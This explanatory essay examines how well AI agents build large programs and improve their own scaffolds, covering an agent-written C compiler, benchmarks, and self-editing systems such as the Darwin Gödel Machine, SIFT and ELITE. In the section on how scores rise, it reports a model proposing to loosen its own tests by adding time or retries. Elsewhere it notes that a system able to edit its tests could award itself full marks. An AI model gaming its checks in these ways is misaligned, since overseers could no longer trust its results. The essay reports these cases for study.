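Time horizons are measured on tasks that last hours or days, but Lanier was worried about programs that take teams of people months or years. The best-documented large program written by AI is a C compiler. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write it in early 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000.

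The compiler can translate the Linux kernel for three processor families, along with several databases and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites for C compilers. It can't compile itself because it is written in Rust and translates only C.

No person supervised the agents while they worked. Each agent chose a task and created a small file that marked the task as taken. It then solved the task and merged its changes with the other agents' changes. A new session, with no memory of the last, read the notes that earlier sessions had left and started on the next task.

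Carlini decided what the compiler should do and specified some of its design, but most of the human effort went into the tests. An agent works toward whatever passes the tests, so Carlini had to make them nearly perfect. New features often broke old ones, so Carlini added a system that checked every change against the existing code.

The agents generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code usually has about a dozen tokens. Nearly everything the agents wrote was therefore reasoning, commands, notes or discarded code, and few human teams would put up with that much rework.

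The agents worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could fix a different failure. The Linux kernel was much harder because it was a single test that either passed or failed. All sixteen agents found the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, the established compiler, for comparison. A program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, and the agents could narrow it down by handing some of them back to GCC. They could work on different bugs by using different selections. At the end, they still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

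Conflicts between pairs are one of the main reasons large programs are hard to build. The compiler project still had these conflicts, but an automatic test made it practical to search for them.

This also explains how an AI with a horizon of about 12 hours could do a job that would take a person months. If every mistake were fatal, an AI that succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks would succeed at a 500-hour task about once in four trillion attempts. But tests make most mistakes temporary, and they divide a long job into many short ones. For this reason, METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Cotra notes that agents have done better on very well-specified projects, including a web browser and a port of a giant game, than a naive reading of their horizons would suggest. In the compiler's case, though, Carlini, not the AI, found a way to divide up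 the kernel.

The project also ran into trouble of the kind Lanier and Parnas described. Near the end, new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the remaining faults and only partly succeeded. The code the compiler produces runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. On some processors, the code for one small part of starting Linux has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took more than 60, so the compiler uses GCC for that part.

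This apparent limit on size was specific to one model. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier, could not compile any large real project. If complexity set a fixed limit, a slightly better model should not have gotten so much further.

A stronger objection is that a C compiler is about as easy to specify as a large program can be. The language has a written standard and decades of collected tests, and another compiler can supply the right answer when the tests don't. Somebody writing the software for a better AI has no finished version to compare it with. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed, but concluded that AI is automating the implementation of software, which makes design and judgement more important.

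### Proofs and video games

A formal proof is even more brittle than a compiler. It is written in a language that a computer can check, and the checker rejects it if a single step is invalid. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, which are similar to prime numbers in multiplication. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math reports that dozens of AI agents directed by its staff converted it into a formal proof in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

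So enormous size and extreme brittleness don't necessarily make something too hard to write. But proofs have an advantage over most software because they divide perfectly. Once the checker has accepted an intermediate result, any later step can use it, no matter how it was proved. Parnas spent years trying to divide the Navy's program this well. Also, nobody asks for changes to the theorem after the proof is finished, and here people had already found the overall argument.

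Another example is the hobby of reconstructing the source code of commercial video games. Companies sell games as machine code, and hobbyists try to write source code that compiles to the same machine code. This used to take teams of volunteers years. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026) that decomp.dev, a site for these projects, was closing because AI was now doing so much of the work. According to the site's announcement, AI had broken the community side of the hobby.

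Decompiling a game suits AI agents because a program can check the result against the original, as TechSpot explains in *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026). An agent can rewrite one small piece, compile it, compare the output with the original, and try again until they match. But the matching source code may still be hard to read, because code with meaningless names and tangled logic can produce exactly the same machine code as a clear version.

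Each of these projects had an exact target before the agents started and depended on an automatic check. They are good evidence that people's limited patience was a large part of the difficulty Lanier saw, but much weaker evidence about software whose purpose is unclear or that other people will have to change later.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

A program can pass every test and still be hard for the next person to work on. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark to measure this and described it in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks based on their own code and defined what they would accept, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover whether the code works, its tests, its style, and whether it changes more than it needs to. Earlier experiments by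 METR found that maintainers would reject many of the changes that passed an older benchmark's automatic tests.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those of the previous version. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the earlier tasks. The score of Kimi K3, an open model from China, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best in its comparison.

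The 49.1% is the model's average score, not the proportion of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainer considers essential, and otherwise earns a weighted share of the points. Because no change can score more than 100%, the proportion that meet all the essential criteria is at least 49.1%, and probably higher.

The benchmark gives short, informal instructions, so the agent has to work out what they leave out. If a user reports a bug in one part of the program, for example, a similar part may have the same bug, and a thorough programmer would look for it there and fix both. Cognition says that models still struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term effects of their changes. Brooks would have classed most of these difficulties as essential complexity.

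However, FrontierCode doesn't show that people do better. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in solutions taken from the projects. In one case, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the project's own code. The people who wrote these changes would probably not score 100% either.

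Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the two more directly, though less rigorously. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by the spring of 2026, though not all agreed. The paper doesn't mention any blind comparison, and Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from a favorable one.

Some of its other evidence is firmer. Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which its engineers had missed, and found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third before release. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

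### What happens after many changes

Lanier complained that each layer of old code locks the one below it in place. A benchmark like FrontierCode tests whether an agent can make one good change to a program that people have kept in order, so its results don't show what state the program would be in after agents had made a thousand changes.

The C compiler is a small sample, but the agents that wrote it showed the same failings as human programmers, as Lanier had suspected non-human programmers might. They often wrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the program, and Carlini had to assign one agent to merge the duplicates. After only two weeks, the program had become hard to change without breaking it, even though it had no old customers or outdated hardware to support. The agents could pass the tests without keeping the code in good condition for later work.

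AI makes it much faster to clean up old code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people find it hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind. Nobody would have spent that long on the fixes, so the errors would have remained.

If agents make a mess quickly and also clean up quickly, the condition of a program depends on how much cleanup its owners ask for relative to new features. Companies in a hurry may still ask mostly for new features. People may also find it harder to tell when the program needs attention. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

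### Developers who were slower with AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that sceptics still cite. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took about 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The surprising result remains good evidence that developers judge their own speed poorly. It also fits the idea that large, old programs are hard for newcomers, because these developers knew their projects' history and unwritten rules, while the AI of the time lacked that knowledge.

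The trial is out of date as a guide to current AI. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. The results leaned towards a speed-up, but METR did not consider them reliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

In METR's later pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The study does not show how fast they would have been without AI, and the task had a simple measure of success. But the gain came from a few months of progress in models, which is a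 good reason not to rely on a trial from early 2025.

### Which of Lanier's difficulties have eased

Trying again after a failure is the part of building large software that has become easiest relative to before. Brittleness used to make large programs slow to build, because people had to find each fault and often got bored or ran out of money first. An agent can run the tests after every change and start again many times. Brittleness even helps the agent a little, since a program that fails completely is easy to recognise as broken.

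Limited memory has also become less of an obstacle, though the change is smaller. The agents that wrote the compiler never held the whole project in memory at once, and they had to start each session by reading to catch up. Written notes and automatic checks made up for much of this, as they do in human teams.

Unclear goals are still a problem. AI is getting better at guessing what people mean, but someone has to decide what a program is for, and a test can only check what its author thought of. Accumulated code is also still a problem, at least for agents that nobody has asked to maintain it. The same agents can clean it up, so the problem may mostly be that people don't make cleanup a priority.

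It is too early to know whether a program that only AI maintains could keep growing for ten years, as Linux has for more than thirty, because agents capable of this work have existed for only about a year. A compiler, a proof and some old games also don't show how well AI would handle a large program with no existing example to copy.

Much of the difficulty of large software therefore came from the limits of the people writing it, which partly answers Lanier's question. AI has overcome some of those limits wherever a program can check the work. The remaining difficulty is mostly in knowing what to build and whether it is right, which may be just as hard for AI as for people.

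The software for building AI is easy to check in some ways and hard in others. A program can easily measure whether training code runs faster, and fairly easily whether a small model predicts text better. But learning systems can keep working despite errors, so a bug in training code may only make the model a little worse. For example, the marking program that gave Apertus's rival far too low a score ran without crashing, so an agent that relies on crashes and failed tests to find its mistakes would have missed the error.

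## Whether a program can rewrite the program that improves it

A coding agent's scaffold is a program, so an agent that can fix other people's code can also try to fix its own. Since 2023, several research groups have built systems that do this repeatedly, with each version writing the next. These systems never change the weights of the agent's language model, but they resemble the seed AI that Yudkowsky proposed because the code being improved also helps make the improvements.

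### Proof before every change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the strictest version of the idea. *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its original code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and a goal expressed as a quantity to maximise. Schmidhuber explains in *2006* (2007), a later overview of AI, that a proof searcher then works through pairs of proofs and programs. It stops when it finds a proof that running the program, which rewrites the machine, will increase that quantity. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than searching longer for a different rewrite. This requirement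 keeps a small improvement from blocking a much larger one, a problem Lanier saw in evolution. The machine may even delete its proof searcher if it proves that doing so serves the goal.

The guarantee is of little use if the machine never finds a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Even this seemingly obvious improvement may not help, because its effect depends on how the model was trained, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms from which it could work out what a model with billions of weights will do with it, and nobody has such axioms. Developers usually add the tool and run tests to see whether it helps.

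### An improver that improves itself

STOP, a system that Eric Zelikman and three colleagues built in 2023, relies on trials instead of proofs. It starts with an "improver", a short program that people wrote. The improver takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the best one.

An improver is also a piece of code, and researchers can score it by measuring how much it improves the solutions to a set of tasks. STOP can therefore give the improver its own code to work on. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) defines each new improver as

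*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

where *û* is the score for improvers and *L* is the language model. The current improver, *I*ₜ₋₁, appears twice because it is both the program doing the work and the code it works on.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports that STOP's improvers discovered search methods that people already used, such as genetic algorithms. The improvers found fewer substantial improvements when Zelikman's team described the scoring program to them in English instead of giving them its code.

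STOP assumes that a program good at improving solutions to other tasks will also be good at improving itself. This is plausible, but the two jobs can require different skills.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings the two jobs closer together by testing agents only on programming. It works as follows:

1. The system starts an archive with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
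2. It picks an agent from the archive to be the parent. High scorers are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
3. From the parent's test logs, the system produces a proposal for one new feature.
4. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
5. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive and faces 50 more tasks. The most promising agents face another 140.

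After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. This was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run took about two weeks, and Fu and colleagues put the cost at more than $22,000.

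The improvements were practical. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view specific lines and replace specific pieces of text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared the system with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so the editor never got better, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad change made further progress harder. The full system beat both. Two of the winning agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. SICA, another self-editing agent from 2025, always uses its best-scoring version so far to make the next edit.

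The comparison with the fixed-editor version matters more for recursive self-improvement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia et al., 2026), a survey about robots, argues that an improvement process is recursive only if changing the process makes the next improvement better than it would otherwise have been. By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine was at least slightly recursive, since its edited agents were better editors than the original. The survey finds that few of the systems it covers make such a change.

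### Why programming is a special case

An agent that gets better at programming usually also gets better at rewriting itself, because rewriting itself is a programming task. Most other skills don't carry over this way. An agent could learn to write excellent sonnets, for example, without getting any better at changing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine might not work outside programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed procedure for proposing changes, which people had designed for coding agents. Hyperagents makes that procedure editable by combining a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

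The researchers tested it on two jobs at once. In the first, the agent read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the second, it wrote reward functions, which score a simulated robot's movements so the robot can learn from them. The table gives the median scores from five runs on tasks the systems had not seen during their search. For predicting acceptance, a perfect score is 1.

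| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

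The improvement in paper review is smaller than it looks, because the initial agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant in either job, but it did about as well without needing the customisation. On Polyglot, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly as much as its predecessor.

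Another experiment tested whether the meta agents had learned anything general. The researchers took meta agents from the runs on papers and robots, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent made no progress, while those from the earlier runs produced graders with a median score of 0.630. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, since transferring it without the task agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

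The experienced meta agents had added code to record scores and keep notes. According to one note, the latest version accepted 94% of papers because the previous change had overcorrected. Later versions could read these notes and avoid repeating mistakes.

This is good evidence that a program can learn to be a better improver, although part of the task was again to format the answers correctly. But experience mostly helped the meta agents early on. When the researchers let the whole system keep changing for 200 rounds, it reached 0.640 with an experienced agent and 0.610 with a new one, and the difference was not significant. If improvement were accelerating, the experienced agent's lead should have grown. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

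### Learning more from each failure

The Darwin Gödel Machine's successors also tried to choose and design changes more carefully. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) picks which agent to edit based on how well that agent's descendants have done. A mediocre agent can therefore be edited more often if its descendants tend to do very well.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this search method but changes the information an agent gets before it edits itself. Earlier systems mostly gave the agent one failed attempt at one task, which makes it hard to tell a real weakness from an accident. The new system also lets an agent compare its own attempts at two different tasks to look for a common problem, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive.

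If an agent fails a task that requires eight things to work, any of the eight could be at fault. If it also fails a second task that shares only two of those requirements, and one fault explains both failures, the fault must be in one of those two. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a simplified model of an agent. In their simulations, the advantage of comparing failures grew when the comparisons made successful repairs more likely, and vanished when they did not.

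Another experiment compared the Mendel Gödel Machine with HGM, giving both the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 200 test runs. On Polyglot, the initial agent scored 50.8%, HGM's best agent 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's 93.2%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's score fell to 79.7% without the comparisons between an agent's own attempts, and to 74.6% without the comparisons between branches.

On SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with checked tasks, the scores were 68.3%, 73.3% and 78.3%. The test had 60 tasks, so the lead over HGM was only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few independent runs. The Polyglot result is much harder to explain by chance.

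### Making tests cheaper

Most of the cost of these systems comes from testing agents, not writing them. In Fu and colleagues' setup, one self-edit cost about 12 cents, and testing the result on 50 Polyglot tasks cost about $6.

Their system, SIFT, therefore asks another language model to judge each new agent first. The judge sees the full code of two agents, but no test results, and says which is better. A comparison costs about 4 cents, and each new agent faces at most ten opponents. SIFT then gives every agent a strength *θ*, chosen so that the probability of agent *i* beating agent *j* is close to

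*θ*ᵢ/(*θ*ᵢ + *θ*ⱼ)

This method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns wins and losses into a single ranking, much like a chess rating. SIFT uses the ranking and test scores to decide which agents to edit and which to test first. It can start editing a promising agent before its test has finished.

SIFT needed far less computing, but the gains in ability were modest. With the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, the initial agent solved 20.0% of the full Polyglot benchmark. SICA reached 25.1%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1%, HGM 30.5% and SIFT 31.1%. SIFT's lead over HGM amounts to one or two tasks out of 225, but its run took under seven hours, cost $34 and used about a tenth of the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

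With OpenAI's o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1% when GPT-5.4 acted as a judge and 29.8% without a judge, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than o3-mini, so some of the skill in the better run came from outside the agent that was meant to improve itself.

### Improving without task scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues went further in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) and removed task scores from the loop. Their system, ELITE, has an agent read its own code and propose seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent and discards versions that don't run or that break basic rules. The agent then reads the remaining versions, decides which features work together, and writes one successor that combines them. If the successor passes stricter basic checks, it becomes the next parent.

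In one round, for example, one version could report whether a command had failed but got stuck on commands with very long outputs. Another could read 100,000 lines of output but didn't report failures. The successor reported failures and could also read outputs of that length.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and HGM, running each system three times with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older systems selected agents by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. The researchers then tested all three systems on those tasks and on two other benchmarks.

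| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE nearly matched the other systems on SWE-bench Pro, even though they had practised on its tasks and ELITE had not, and it did better on the other two benchmarks. It took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, compared with 43 hours and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was further behind on SWE-bench Pro but still slightly ahead on the other two.

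The basic checks were essential. One of the seven versions in the first successful round ran without crashing but solved only 3.3% of the tasks. When the researchers removed the checks completely, ELITE's final agents averaged 52.0% across the three benchmarks, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

Surprisingly, an agent can improve this much without finding out whether its changes help. The likely reason is that current models' training already covers a lot of what makes a good coding agent, and the initial agent was very basic. If so, the method might stop working once further improvement requires ideas that aren't already common in other people's software.

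### How scores can rise without better agents

A system that tests many agents and keeps the highest scorer will sometimes keep a lucky one. This happened when Fu and colleagues ran SIFT on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The initial agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search, and the highest-scoring descendant solved 19. But in three runs on all 89 tasks, the initial agent averaged 26 and the descendant 25.

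Luck could easily explain the difference. If twenty agents each had a 28% chance of solving every task, the luckiest would typically solve about 20 of the 50. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which leaves somewhat less room for luck, but the descendant's main new feature was also switched off by default. This appeared in the judge model's comments on the code. The agent that the judge model ranked highest had solved only 18 tasks in the search but averaged 32.7 on the full benchmark.

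An agent can also become too specialised in the tasks used to select it. Ren and colleagues tried a version of ELITE that tested the seven candidates in each round on SWE-bench Pro and kept the winner. The agent's score on that benchmark rose to 91.7%, but its score on Polyglot was 62.0%, slightly below the initial agent's. They ran this version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A third possibility is that the system makes the test easier. In some of SIFT's runs, the model that diagnosed failures proposed giving agents more time or more retries. Fu and colleagues blocked changes to the testing code, so none of these proposals affected the final results.

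Revising an agent's scaffold may not be worth the effort, even when it brings a real improvement, if simply trying again works better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Terminal-Bench, allowing five attempts per task. The initial agent averaged 68.2% across three models. Letting it make five attempts and choose the best answer itself raised the average to 72.3%, while using the attempts to revise the scaffold gave 67.4%.

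A revised scaffold could still be worthwhile if it helped with new tasks, since its users would not have to repeat the search. To test this, Wang and colleagues revised the scaffold using 45 tasks, chose the best version using 10 others, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revision.

This seriously challenges claims about self-improving scaffolds, but it does not directly test the systems above. Wang and colleagues used a different method and ran only five rounds. They also suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for a better scaffold to improve results, because a basic prompt and a single tool are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve.

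The benefits were much larger in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games without instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its scaffold while playing, with the same limit on moves. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for comparing images and marking routes. However, each scaffold was for one game, so these results show that agents can adapt to a new problem, but not that they become better at improving themselves in general.

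### Whether the gains carry over and keep coming

Scaffold improvements developed with one model often help other models. An agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%, and that of o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. Liu and colleagues developed a scaffold with Qwen and used it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 96.9% of Polyglot.

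The evidence on other tasks is mixed. In 2025, an agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the initial agent's score. In Ren and colleagues' comparison a year later, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents gained nothing on Polyglot. One possible explanation is that the models of early 2025 needed help with basics useful on any task, such as editing files, while newer models manage well enough with crude tools. The remaining gains would then be more specific to each benchmark. A scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine developed on Polyglot raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 16.7% to 26.7%, while HGM's lowered it to 13.3%.

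Progress also tends to slow down. In the ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first successful change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. With Claude Opus 5.5 and a better initial scaffold, the score rose more steadily, from 71.7% to 83.3% over six changes. Such slowdowns are hard to interpret on benchmarks, because an agent that already solves more than 90% of the tasks has little room to improve its score.

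### How much of the bootstrapping problem this solves

All these systems depend on parts that people chose and that the agents could not change in the main experiments. In every system researchers have built, those parts include the model's weights.

| System | What it can rewrite | What decides which changes survive | What else people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (theory only) | All of its code | Mathematical proof | The initial axioms and the goal |
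| STOP | The improver | Scores on tasks | The tasks and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Programming tests | The tests, the archive's rules and the procedure for proposing changes |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Tests in several fields | The tests and the rules for choosing parents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Programming tests | The tests, the search rules and the kinds of comparison |
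| SIFT | The agent's scaffold | A judge model and programming tests | The tests, the judge and the search rules |
| ELITE | The agent's scaffold | The agent's own reading of the code, and basic checks | The checks and the procedure for combining changes |

Researchers have good reasons to keep the tests fixed, since a system that can edit its own test can give itself full marks. The rules for choosing parents are less risky to change, and Hyperagents tried this in a preliminary experiment. The main obstacle to changing the weights is cost.

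These systems solve a small version of the bootstrapping problem. People wrote a crude first agent, which then wrote better versions of itself. Some of those versions were also better at writing the next one, which doesn't happen when a compiler recompiles itself.

But the crude first agent was easy to write only because it contained a language model, and an agent's performance depends heavily on that model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests, the same final scaffold solved nearly twice as many tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with o3-mini. Agents have become good at writing scaffolds, which can help a model use more of its ability. To raise that ability, an agent would have to improve the code that trains the model. Zhang and colleagues designed their system with this in mind but left it for later because training a model takes so much computing.

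## Whether AI can write programs that learn and adapt

Good training code is harder to write than a good scaffold because the programmer writes only the rules by which the model changes. microgpt's 200 lines determine how its weights change after each mistake, but nobody could have predicted from reading them that the program would produce the made-up name "kamon". Anyone who programs a complex adaptive system has this problem, whether its parts are weights, simulated ants or AI agents that read one another's work.

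An AI can make such a program faster, so that the chips do the same calculations in less time and produce much the same model. It can also invent a better learning system, which gets more ability out of the same data and computing. The speedup has a limit, because no code can make a chip run faster than its maximum rate. Nobody knows of a similar limit close to today's learning methods, and Good's argument depends mainly on better learning methods.

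### Why a learning program is hard to check

A programmer can check a sorting program by seeing whether the list comes out in order, but a learning program has no such correct answer to check against. Researchers have to train a model with it, which can take weeks, and compare the result with what other programs produce. AI agents can therefore think of many more changes than they can test. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a model that partly addresses this problem by using the results so far to pick the most promising candidate to run next. Agents with this help got as far in about 15 hours as agents without it did in 24.

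The results also vary by chance, because training usually starts from random weights. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of *s*, and a change improves the average result by *d*. For the improvement to be twice as large as its standard error, a researcher needs about

*n* = 8(*s*/*d*)²

runs of both the old and the new version. That is 8 runs of each if the improvement is as large as the usual variation, and 32 if it is half as large. Nobody trains a frontier model 64 times to test one idea. Trying many ideas makes luck more of a problem. If an agent tests 100 changes that do nothing, the luckiest will typically look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average.

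Researchers therefore test most ideas on small models, and then have to guess whether the results will hold for large ones.

### Learning rules found by search

Before language models could program, researchers at Google tried to evolve a program that could learn. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used a form of genetic programming in which every program had three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. All three parts started empty, and evolution could fill them from a set of 65 simple operations, mostly high-school mathematics such as multiplying two numbers. The researchers left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

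Only a tiny fraction of possible programs are useful. Even on the easy problem of fitting a linear formula to data, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method. The search compensated by testing thousands of programs a second on each processor.

When an evolutionary search scored programs on a single task, it wrote the correct weights straight into the code, so the program had nothing to learn. When the search used 100 tasks with different correct weights, fixed weights no longer worked, and it produced backpropagation for a small neural network. A search for learning programs may find one that doesn't learn unless the tests require learning.

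The researchers had made that experiment easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs. They later allowed the fuller list of operations and used small photographs as data. The best evolved program classified 84.06% of new images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a simple network designed by people. The evolved program added noise to its inputs, standardised the size of its gradients and combined weights from different stages of training. People had already invented similar techniques, and the program was far less accurate than the best image classifiers of 2020.

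Real and colleagues then had to work out how the evolved programs worked, which they did by removing pieces of code to see what got worse. On a task with ten kinds of image, 24 of 30 runs used the average of the weights to set the size of each learning step. None of the 30 comparison runs did this, and the researchers did not know why it helped.

The best rule also depended on the amount of data. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way to add noise inside the network, which stops it from memorising the examples. None of the runs with 800 examples did. This is one reason a discovery from a small experiment may be useless in a large one.

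A later project at Google DeepMind searched for a reinforcement learning rule, which determines how an agent changes after it receives a reward. People normally write such rules as equations. In a forerunner, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had found a rule in toy environments that also worked moderately well on Atari video games. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used a much larger search:

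1. A neural network, the "meta-network", serves as the learning rule. Its weights are random at first, so the rule is useless.
2. Many agents use this rule to learn, each in its own environment.
3. The system measures how well the agents do, and calculates how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would affect their performance.
4. It adjusts the meta-network and repeats the process.

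The resulting rule, DiscoRL, matched or beat the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks. It also worked in games that weren't used in the search, and it trained agents with far more weights and data than the agents used to find it. The rule's performance improved as the researchers added more environments to the search.

This is the clearest case of a machine finding a better learning rule, and the result held at a larger scale. But people wrote the program that searched for the rule, and the rule is a set of weights, so AI did not write software here. The weights are even harder to read than evolved code. The tests covered only games and simulated worlds.

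### Making training code faster

AI has written code that speeds up the training of its own successors, though at first only slightly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, other software scores each version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster.

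That shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so by Amdahl's law, speeding it up could shorten training only slightly. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%. According to Google DeepMind, this kind of work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

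Some later gains were larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Google sells access to AlphaEvolve, and it is unclear how efficient Klarna's code was before.

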